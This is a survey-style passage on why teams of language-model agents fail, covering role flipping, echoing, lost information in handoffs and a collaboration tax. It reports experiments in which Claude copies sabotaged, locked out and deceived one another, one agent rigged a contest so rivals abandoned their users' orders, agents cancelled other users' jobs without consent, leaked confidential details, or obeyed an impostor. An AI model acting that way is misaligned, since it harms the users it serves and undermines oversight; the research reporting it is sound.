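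Some failures do not fit any single MAST mode, including one of three that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov examined closely after comparing team designs on prediction-market questions. In that failure, agents looking for consensus settled near the middle of their estimates. In another, agents criticised a correct minority view until it disappeared, which the researchers classed as a communication breakdown. In the remaining one, a pipeline reached a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, which is clearly a verification failure.

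### Whether better models remove the failures

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures in their list. They argue by analogy with human organisations, which can fail badly when the structure is wrong even if their people are capable. The ChatDev repairs are consistent with this, but they only show that design matters when the model is fixed. A much better model might cope with a badly designed team's vague roles by itself.

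Some of the Berkeley researchers later worked with colleagues at IBM to apply MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses outages in computer systems (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*). They ran the agent on three newer models of different strength.

| Model | Average share of true causes found | Failure modes per failed run | Runs with lost history |
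|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Stronger models made fewer errors in each failed run, and the strongest never lost its history. Incorrect verification remained a problem, appearing in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, according to Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure. The link is partly true by definition, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis after checking it must have checked it badly. The same article lists incorrect verification both as a fatal failure mode and as one from which a run can recover.

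Jha and colleagues also looked for the causes behind the symptoms. In many failed runs, the agent had never fetched the decisive evidence, often because it had not followed the link from the failing component to the one that caused the trouble. Agents rarely ignored evidence they had already fetched. When the researchers changed only the order of investigation, so that it led from the symptom towards the cause, the score for getting the right answer in most repeated runs improved by 14 to 70%, depending on the model. An annotator might label a run that lacked the decisive evidence as incorrect verification, but a stricter final check would only have revealed that the answer was wrong, and the agent would still have had to search in the right place.

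Both of these studies tested agents working alone, so they can show which weaknesses persist in newer models but not how those models behave in a team. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied interaction by recording more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, with agents built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and other recent models. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation, had private files and could reach the others only by message. In some scenarios the parties had opposed interests, as in contract negotiations, and in others they shared a goal, as when several specialists prepared a legal document.

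Even when the agents shared a goal, the lead agent often contacted none of the others, although it could look them up in a directory. It contacted them mainly when the task text named the documents they held. In one antitrust case, the lead reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but an agent it had never contacted had the file. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes redid a calculation.

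They sort the failures they observed into 20 modes, grouped under discovery and delegation, consistency of records, verification, and conduct. The conduct group is largely new compared with MAST, because agents with different employers can leak secrets or mislead one another. In a dispute over a service contract, two agents filed matching records of a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the fault.

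Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated tagging and say their claims are about which failures occur, not how often. The study therefore shows that strong models still fail to ask and to check, but it cannot show whether they do so less often than GPT-4o did.

Training models specifically to collaborate has brought only modest gains so far. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports such training for three small models with four to eight billion parameters, with an automatic judge applying the MAST definitions before and after. The share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with a verification or termination failure fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. These figures can't be compared with those in MAST, which are shares of labels. Results from such small models are also weak evidence about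 the strongest ones.

The 2026 results support part of the conjecture. Better models lose their place less often and accumulate fewer errors in a run, but they still accept unchecked results. None of these studies ran the same team with both an older and a newer model, which a direct test would require.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

A developer who wants to repair a team needs to know where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a defined problem, automated failure attribution. They start from a failed run in which agents take turns. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Leave everything before that step as it was, replace the step with a correct one, and let the rest of the run adjust. Then

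Δ(i, t) = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If a run has several, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the login example, that would probably be the supervisor's first instruction, since including a phone number there would have prevented the failure. MAST instead labels the phone agent's silence as the failure. Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer who followed the first would correct the supervisor, which had no way of knowing the login rule.

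Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 teams in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating them, or 27 minutes per failure. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes check the websites it had visited to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own judgements before discussing them.

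Language models were much less accurate than the experts' agreed answers. Zhang and colleagues tried showing a model the whole trace at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One, a carefully hand-built team of five agents, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent usually takes many steps, so a wrong guess about the step can still identify the right agent.

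Failures are harder to diagnose in longer traces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, cite accuracies of around 15% for traces of ten steps and almost zero for traces approaching a hundred. They think models pick out conspicuous errors rather than the ones that caused the failure. For example, a search might return incomplete results and the next agent might invent the missing content. The incomplete search is easy to spot, but another search could have repaired it. The invented content ruins the answer because later agents have no reason to doubt it.

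One method asks a model to list possible errors and draw a graph of which steps depend on which. The model then predicts whether correcting the suspected steps would change the outcome. This improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods, which is useful, but accuracy was low to begin with. The method also doesn't rerun the team to check whether the corrections work.

Naming the kind of failure is much easier than finding its cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best of four automatic judges reached a kappa of 0.76 with human category labels, close to the MAST annotator's 0.77. It also warns that "an agent is sometimes the wrong causal unit". An out-of-date document can lead to a plausible but wrong plan, which a worker carries out faithfully and a competent verifier catches too late. A broken test can make correct work look faulty. The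 paper recommends rerunning the same work with one thing changed, such as the agent or the test environment, to see whether the failure persists. If the evidence does not distinguish between the possible causes, the right verdict is "unresolved".

### Failures that a single trace cannot show

MAST and Who&When both start from records of individual runs, so they cover only failures that a reader can find there. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, started from risk management. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six failure modes for teams whose agents all belong to one organisation. The list has no percentages because the researchers did not count failures in traces. They distinguish a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system fails, from a risk, which also accounts for probability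 and harm. The distinction applies to MAST too, since step repetition may only waste time while a rare withheld message can ruin the task.

Three of the six overlap with MAST. Inter-agent communication failures include misread messages, lost information and conversations that go in circles. In cascading reliability failures, one agent's mistake passes to others, which build on it. Deficient theory of mind means an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants, as the phone agent may have done when it left out the login rule.

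Mixed-motive dynamics are harder to see in a trace, because each agent may be doing its job well. For example, a company's personnel agent may try to get new employees working quickly while its security agent tries to keep the number of open accounts low. New employees could then spend their first week unable to log in, even though each agent is pursuing its own goal.

Conformity bias and monoculture collapse can be invisible in a single run. Under conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors when they should be judging independently. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. If three copies check a contract and all overlook the same clause, the trace contains no loop, no ignored advice and no withheld message. An annotator who did not already know about the clause would see three careful reviews that agree. To discover the shared weakness,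 a developer would have to compare the copies' errors on many contracts with known answers, then compare those errors with a different model's.

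## Confusion over roles, goals and authority

When a developer asks one copy of a model to write a program and another to review it, the two copies usually differ only in their instructions. The reviewer's context begins with a sentence such as "You are a code reviewer", and without that sentence it would write the program as readily as the other copy. The same instructions are its only source of information about the team's goal and whose orders to follow. They stay the same length as the context grows, so a 50-word role description makes up 10% of a 500-word context but only 1% of a 5,000-word one. By then, the other agent may have written much of the rest.

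An agent that infers who has authority from the text it reads can obey the wrong person. Bau Lab (2026) records a case in which someone posing as an agent's owner wrote to it in a new channel, where it had no earlier conversation to compare. The agent accepted the claim and handed over control of its system. But another agent in the same project recognised and rejected every variant in a long series of attempts to give it false instructions.

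### Role flipping and endless conversations

Li, Hammoud and colleagues described in *CAMEL* (2023) what happens when two language models talk to each other with no person in between. A user supplied an idea, such as a program that trades shares, and a pair of roles. One copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo played a stock trader who gave instructions, and another played a Python programmer who carried them out. In some conversations the programmer began giving instructions and the trader followed them. Li and colleagues call this role flipping. In others the programmer repeated the instruction, or promised to act and never did. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye long after the useful work had ended, and a few recognised that they were in a loop but could not leave it.

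Li and colleagues wrote "Never flip roles!" into the instructions and made each agent label its messages, "Instruction" for the trader and "Solution" for the programmer. The harness ended the conversation if the programmer gave an instruction, if the trader gave none for three rounds, or if the pair reached 40 messages. The trader could also end it with an agreed codeword. They give no rates, so the paper doesn't show how common role flips were or how much the wording helped. The labels make flips easy to count. *Under the Surface* (2024), a study of model-generated text, counts a flip in CAMEL-style dialogues when an agent uses only its partner's label. That check would miss a programmer who gave orders under the heading "Solution".

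The thank-you loops occur because a simple harness prompts an agent to reply to every incoming message, so agents need a way to send no reply. *MARG* (2024), a system in which a leader and several workers review scientific papers, gave its agents a set phrase for "no reply" and intervened whenever a message repeated an earlier one. Agents in the later frameworks that MAST covers still had trouble stopping, and they failed to recognise the end of the task far more often than they stepped outside a role.

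### Whether roles and leaders help

A developer can enforce an agent's role through permissions as well as instructions. If the harness does not let the reviewer edit files, the reviewer cannot take over the programmer's job, whatever its context contains. *TeamBench* (2026) enforced roles this way and tested the resulting teams on 13 models. The teams still rarely outperformed single agents on average, and the verifiers accepted many submissions that failed. Permissions keep agents in their roles but do not make them perform those roles well. In the game-building experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), neither written roles nor an appointed chief executive made much difference.

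Fixed roles can also put a weak agent in charge. A team might do better to work out for itself who knows most and follow that member, as human groups tend to do once they know who the expert is. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether agents do this. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and their error was the total number of places by which the ranking differed from NASA's. One agent, the expert, had received NASA's reasoning about every item. The researchers measured how much the team lost by not simply adopting the expert's answer:

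gap = (E_team − E_expert) / E_expert

where E is the error. When the team had to discover the expert for itself, the gap was 78.7%. When the researchers told everyone who the expert was, using prompts they had tuned to encourage deference, it was 81.8%, which is the same within the margin of error. A similar task about a yacht fire gave 55.6% and 58.6%. In a third task, about a student election, naming the expert did help, but the gap was still 73.5%. The agents mostly failed to follow the expert, even when they knew who it was.

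The transcripts suggest that this happens because agents compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert gave reasons not to move a heating unit up the list, and another agent acknowledged them but proposed moving it up a little as a compromise. On the Moon task, the gap was larger in teams that compromised more (a correlation of 0.55) and smaller in teams that deferred more (−0.44). It also widened as teams grew from two agents to eight. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the habit, though they did not test this. Compromising does have one advantage, since the team's result barely worsened when they told one agent to sabotage the ranking.

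These tasks used small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The same paper also tested stronger models on exam questions. Teams that were not told who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. The paper's headline attributes those figures to teams that were told, but its scores imply gaps of about 4% to 24% for them. Compared with the best single model, teams without the hint finished within two points on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on a mathematics test. Teams with the hint beat that model on four of the five, by up to eight points, but the hint named the strongest agent for each question separately, which no working team could know in advance. The evidence for diluted expertise is therefore strong on the ranking tasks and weak on the exams, where discussion without the hint brought no gain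 over the best member and usually lowered scores only slightly.

All of these teams worked towards one result. A shared goal and clear roles do not guarantee good conduct, either. Researchers at Anthropic built a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team with both, and found that the teams reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Agents that serve different people have a further problem, because they have no common goal to help them settle disagreements.

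### Agents that take their partner's side

Role flipping does more damage when the two roles have opposed interests. Researchers at Salesforce studied this in conversations between a customer's agent and a seller's agent. They used the term "echoing" for cases where an agent abandons its own identity and takes on its partner's. In one example, an agent that was supposed to book a hotel room for a customer began to write like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. A human customer would probably have objected, but neither agent was still representing the customer.

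*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino et al., 2025) paired 22 customer agents, built on models from four companies at various reasoning settings, with three seller agents. The pairs booked hotel rooms, bought cars and negotiated supply contracts in more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for whether an agent had dropped its role, and it agreed with human readers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. Customer agents did so more often than sellers. The researchers suggest this is because training gives models more practice at the company's side of such conversations.

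Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations in every setting, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply contracts to 58% in car sales. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and non-reasoning models 37.7%. Rates were about the same at low reasoning effort (32.7%) and high (32.9%). Model size did not explain the differences, since the small Llama 3.1 models echoed in only about one conversation in ten. Most models did not echo at all in a medical consultation, where doctor and patient want the same thing and the doctor plainly has the authority.

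Agents that echoed their partner first did so at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted about nine turns. This fits the idea that agents lose their role as the context fills with their partner's words, although the models that echoed least did so early, around the third or fourth turn. Standard measures would not have caught the problem, because every conversation checked for echoing had ended in a completed sale or booking, as about 93% of all conversations did.

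Stronger wording helped a little. When Shekkizhar and colleagues told customer agents explicitly that they were not responsible for the hotel's revenue, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept echoing at about the same rate. Requiring each reply to state the agent's role in one field and put the message in another worked better, cutting echoing to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It leaves out the model with the worst rate because Gemini 2.5 did not support the format alongside tools.

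### Three copies with contradictory orders

Echoing agents give way too easily, but in one of the experiments that Anthropic reported in August 2026, copies with incompatible orders fought. The company based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers. All three had orders to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, but each had a different target language. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

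All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others' by shutting down rival programs, locking one another out and disguising their own code. The sabotage grew more aggressive over time.

Each copy can easily mistake the others for hostile agents. Its context contains a legitimate instruction from its user and evidence that somebody keeps undoing its work, but no sign that two other agents received equally legitimate instructions. When it restores its own version, the other two see the same evidence of interference, and once real sabotage begins, the suspicion of hostility is correct. Sharing a model should have helped, because each copy could have considered what it would do if its own user had asked for a different language. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring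 failure to think about the other agents' goals.

A run could end with one agent winning by force and locking the rest out, with all but one giving up (which Anthropic calls passivity), or with all three agreeing on a truce. Some runs never settled.

| Model | How the 120 runs went |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
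| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled; dozens still unresolved after four hours |

Sonnet 5's place comes from *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong. The 98% for Mythos 5 makes its runs sound more peaceful than they were, because in some of them one agent won by force before undoing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic adds that stronger models are not reliably better at making peace, and that their skill lets them use force sooner.

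A truce could also fail the users without their knowledge. In many runs the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. This was the right outcome because none of them had the authority to choose the language. In several Mythos 5 runs they instead held a contest to see which version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. After it won, the other two handed over the codebase and dropped their users' instructions. The experiment covers one task and one company's models, and every agent had enough power over the shared machine to shut the others out. It therefore shows how such a conflict can develop but gives little evidence of how often one would arise.

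### Separate agents for separate users

Users' requests compete more often than they contradict each other. In *Worse Together*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users shared a limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and usually ran each one 20 times, on up to five models. They chose requests that current models can handle easily, so that a poor result would reflect poor coordination.

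The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in teams that could exchange messages, except for the last row, which covers all the models tested.

| Environment | What the users share | Coordinator against team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A nightly token allowance for research jobs | 64% against 30% of the best possible value | A lead that ranked the jobs by value |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | 92% against 81% of the best possible value | A common order of priority, with the last item dropped |
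| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84.3% against 70.5% of urgent patients properly booked | Firmer booking instructions |
| Personal assistant | A group food order or booking | A user's special request honoured about twice as often | A block on checkout until the agent had read its messages |

In the API key environment, users described their deadlines and what would happen if they missed them, and the agents had to infer which jobs mattered most. Without messages, the Opus 5 team reached only 7% of the best possible value. With messages, larger teams failed mainly because agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen, 10% did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not fully explain the drop.

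GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The higher scores came from some agents overriding people who had not consented, but they count as success when performance is measured by total value.

Claude teams improved when the researchers added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. The ranking seems to have mattered more than the lead, because in the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that had no lead but knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well as a team with one.

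In the clinic, an agent booking an urgent patient had to move a routine appointment and find the routine patient another time. Instead, Opus 5 agents often offered the urgent patient a later date, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a place on a waiting list or advice to go to an emergency department. The most effective instructions forbade such substitutes, told agents to act on news that arrived through another caller, and required them to book before the call ended. These instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95.3%, above the coordinator's original 84.3%, but the researchers tested them only on the team, so the result does not show that a team is better. Letting agents exchange messages did not help, probably because they could all already read the same patient notes. On the runs both completed, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them.

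In the personal assistant environment, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and an agent placed the order for everybody. The request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order, but it was in the agent's context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Claude cases to find a repair. Allowing only a lead to check out did no better than an unchanged rerun. A leader helps when nobody sets priorities, but not when a message arrives too late. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of the Opus 5 failures, compared with 45.5% for an unchanged rerun, and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 failures, compared with 30.3%.

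The scores come directly from each environment's records, but Claude models judged whether an agent had consented or invented a claim, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones. The 74 scenarios outside the merge queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running it once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so most research groups could not run it repeatedly.

A coordinator is also not always an option, since people who share a codebase or a calendar may not want one agent to read all their requests. Even when they accept one, it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Org-Agent* (2026) found that a single agent built on GPT-4o mini lost 4.58 points on arranging meetings for each extra user it served, while a system designed for groups lost 1.67. Both were tested on *Muses-Bench*, which gives one agent several users with conflicting goals, private information and different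 levels of authority. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 85.6% across the benchmark, and no model scored above 64.8% on meetings.

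## Information lost between agents

Agents that agree on their roles and priorities can still fail when one of them needs a fact that is only in another's context. In MAST's login example, the phone agent never passed on the username rule. Most handoffs carry this risk, because a message usually leaves out some of what the sender knew, and the recipient cannot recover what is missing.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent will estimate a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help, so the agents must exchange the types to settle the question. Chu and Shen tested three models on 60 order checks that also covered capacity and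 temperature. Combining the agents' estimates with a standard formula gave 44 right answers, and forwarding the specifications gave 60.

### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela put the general point in terms of information theory in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent would have in its context, and M the messages that a team writes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality is

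I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Rewriting a text cannot add information about the answer and may remove some. In the connector example, the two types together carry one bit of information about whether they match, and the two estimates carry none.

The best possible predictor working from C makes no more errors than the best one working from M, because anyone who has C can write M by the team's procedure and then answer as its recipient would. Some results available from C may not be available from M.

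The argument assumes ideal predictors, but a real model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a long context. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, the part the model uses. The inequality does not determine whether the message M or the degraded context carries more information, so a team can still outperform a single agent that uses a long context badly. It does not determine the size of the loss either, which is zero if M contains everything relevant to the answer. The argument also assumes that one agent could hold all of C, which is false when the facts belong to different companies or exceed the context limit.

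Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models. They varied the cap on thinking tokens from 100 to 10,000, keeping it equal across systems. In the sequential design, one of five team designs, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn, and a final agent combined their outputs.

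With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 37.9% for the sequential team and 38.8% for the best team, a debate. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the sequential team 38.7%, but the three teams whose agents each received the whole question nearly matched the single agent at 42.0 to 42.3%. The two teams that divided the question did worst, which fits the idea that handoffs cause the loss. At 100 tokens, too few for any system to reason, four of the five teams beat the single agent. The comparison did not favour single agents, because they used far fewer tokens than teams under these caps.

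The reasoning records give a rough idea of how often a team loses an answer it has already found. In a comparison on 1,175 questions using Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. The same happened to the single agent in nine of the 72. In most of these cases, the system that answered wrongly had never written down the right answer.

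Tran and Kiela also looked for the exception by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent did better, but at 70% the sequential team did. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead at the heaviest level. The experiment shows that a crossover exists, but real documents are rarely 70% noise, so it does not show how long an ordinary context must be to reach it.

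### Long contexts against handoffs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models that crossover as a tradeoff between two losses. The attention tax is the extra chance of failure at each step from a longer context, and the handoff tax is the loss each time a fresh agent takes over from a summary. The paper expresses the loss at a step as g = −log(1 − ε), where ε is the step's chance of failure, so that losses add up over a task.

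Their running example is a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context. They assume that each token adds 0.000005 to the cost of a step, that a summary is 300 tokens long, and that a handoff costs 0.02. At transaction t, a single agent carries 400(t − 1) tokens that a fresh agent would not have, while the fresh agent carries the summary. A handoff therefore pays for itself once

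0.000005 × (400(t − 1) − 300) > 0.02

which happens from the twelfth transaction. Handoffs before that point run at a loss, so a team with a new agent for every transaction comes out ahead overall only on ledgers of 22 or more. If longer contexts did no harm, it would never come out ahead, which is the sceptics' conclusion.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also tested one model on a real ledger task. They measured the two taxes separately and predicted that a team whose agents each handled five transactions would overtake a single agent at a depth of ten. The team did better at all three depths they tested (20, 50 and 100), and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test shorter ledgers, so the predicted crossover at ten has not been confirmed.

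### Summaries of summaries

The loss from handing work between agents depends on how they write their summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent that doesn't know the rules fails within one life, but an agent given a 300-character note of them succeeds almost every time. Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each and passed only a 300-character note to the next. Both met the same situations in the same order.

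All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight lives, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after two and a half to four. Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience was lost in the notes.

To find the cause, Liu varied what each note's writer could read and what the next agent received. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of 5 in the last four lives, on the ten games where its loss was largest.

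| What each new agent receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because one agent plays throughout | 4.24 |

A fresh copy with the full record did as well as the original agent. This supports the view of Imas and colleagues that copies can pass on their complete working state. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record. Across all 56 games, writing from the full record raised the score from 3.77 to 4.16, and the single agent reached 4.41. The effect was larger in the ten games in the table because they were the worst cases.

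Liu attributes the loss to what agents leave out of their notes. Agents write down conclusions, but a rule that takes several lives to discover first appears only as puzzling observations. The writer does not know that these matter and omits them, so the next agent cannot compare them with its own. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions helped little. Longer notes and access to the full record helped more. Liu therefore recommends storing the full record outside the context and writing every summary from it. The games are synthetic, so the size of the loss may not carry over to software or office work.

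Summaries also tend to drop restrictions. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports that handoffs keep the facts the next agent needs to act but lose the conditions on their use, so a confidential detail looks like ordinary information. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), by Sun, Wang and colleagues at Shenzhen University, studies safety blockers, which are conditions that someone must meet before work can continue. For example, "Do not pay until the manager approves" might become "approval is pending", which the next agent can note and ignore. Every blocker survived when the researchers passed on its status directly, but compression and several other kinds of handoff repeatedly weakened the blockers.

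### Two halves of a maze

Agents in a conversation can ask for what a summary left out. In another of their tests, Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual of yes-or-no entries and another an error code to look up. When the second agent sent the code first, the pair answered all 100 questions within 64 tokens of messages. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the pair answered 74. A compact encoding of the whole manual also worked for small manuals, so asking is not always necessary. But sending everything can make the reader's task harder. Given a complete manual of 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions. It needed a much larger thinking allowance to answer all 25.

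*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) studied freer conversations. Two agents received maps of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to agree on every move. They could describe the maze however they liked. The maze below comes from the study's prompts. S is the start, G the goal, # a wall, a dot a clear square and ? a hidden one.

| Row | First agent's map | Second agent's map | Both maps combined |
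|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `S . ? ? ?` | `S ? . . .` | `S . . . .` |
| 2 | `. ? . . ?` | `? . ? ? #` | `. . . . #` |
| 3 | `# ? ? ? .` | `? # . . ?` | `# # . . .` |
| 4 | `? . . . ?` | `# ? ? ? .` | `# . . . .` |
| 5 | `. ? ? # G` | `? # # ? G` | `. # # # G` |

One shortest route, with each square written as (row, column), is (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3), (3,4), (3,5), (4,5), (5,5). The first agent can see three of the seven squares between start and goal, and the second agent can see the other four, so neither can plan the route alone.

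Suppose the second agent lists its five walls column first, as (5,2), (2,3), (1,4), (2,5) and (3,5), without stating the order. The first agent reads them row first and treats every other hidden square as clear. With (1,4) and (2,3) marked as walls, the only way out of the top left corner appears to be down through (3,2). That square is a wall, and stepping into a wall ends the game. The first agent could have detected the mix-up, because its own map shows (2,3) and (3,5) as clear.

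Two copies of Grok 3 made almost the same mistake. One counted rows first and the other counted columns first. When the second reported a wall on a square that was clear on the first agent's map, the first agent accepted the report and apologised for suggesting the move.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on larger mazes, running each model 100 times. Half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when one agent received both half-maps, and nearly all did worse when two copies worked together. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, two copies of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39, although both models can solve such mazes alone.

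In its opening messages, o3 wrote out its whole map with coordinates, named the corner it counted from and asked about particular hidden squares, while GPT-4.1 mini described only the squares next to the start. Working together, the two models averaged 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 then copied its partner's looser style.

This led to a remedy called relay inference, in which a strong model opens the conversation and a copy of the weaker model then takes its place. One opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 saw only half the map, so it could not reveal the route, but its message established how the pair would describe the maze. Bringing in o3 helped less the longer the weaker pair had already talked.

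### The collaboration tax

A maze is one kind of task, and a gap found there might be peculiar to grids. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, a study from the University of Notre Dame, extended the method to 32 puzzles. Some are spatial, like the maze. Others are relational, such as questions about a family tree, or involve constraints, such as fitting meetings into several people's calendars. The collaboration tax is

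tax = (score of one agent with the whole problem) − (score of two copies with half each)

The researchers tested 11 models on every puzzle, with 50 runs each, and let each pair exchange messages up to 50 times. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1. The single agent reviewed its answer once before submitting it, to make up for not having a partner to check it. In another control, one agent received both halves in the same partial form as the pair. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

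| Kind of puzzle | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two copies, half each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

A single agent lost at most 0.05 when merging the two halves. The other 80 to 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to merge them together. The puzzles were meant to be solvable by one agent, but two of the 32 did not meet this goal, and weaker models struggled with the spatial puzzles even when working alone.

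More capable models lose less when a problem is split between agents. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932, compared with 0.994 for one copy with the whole problem. On constraint puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sun and colleagues say the loss shrinks with capability without exception. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because their chart appears to rank the models by average loss rather than by a separate measure of ability.

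To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations and grouped them into four stages. A language model then judged every run on each stage. Its judgments showed substantial agreement with those of human experts on the first three stages and moderate agreement on the fourth, recomputing.

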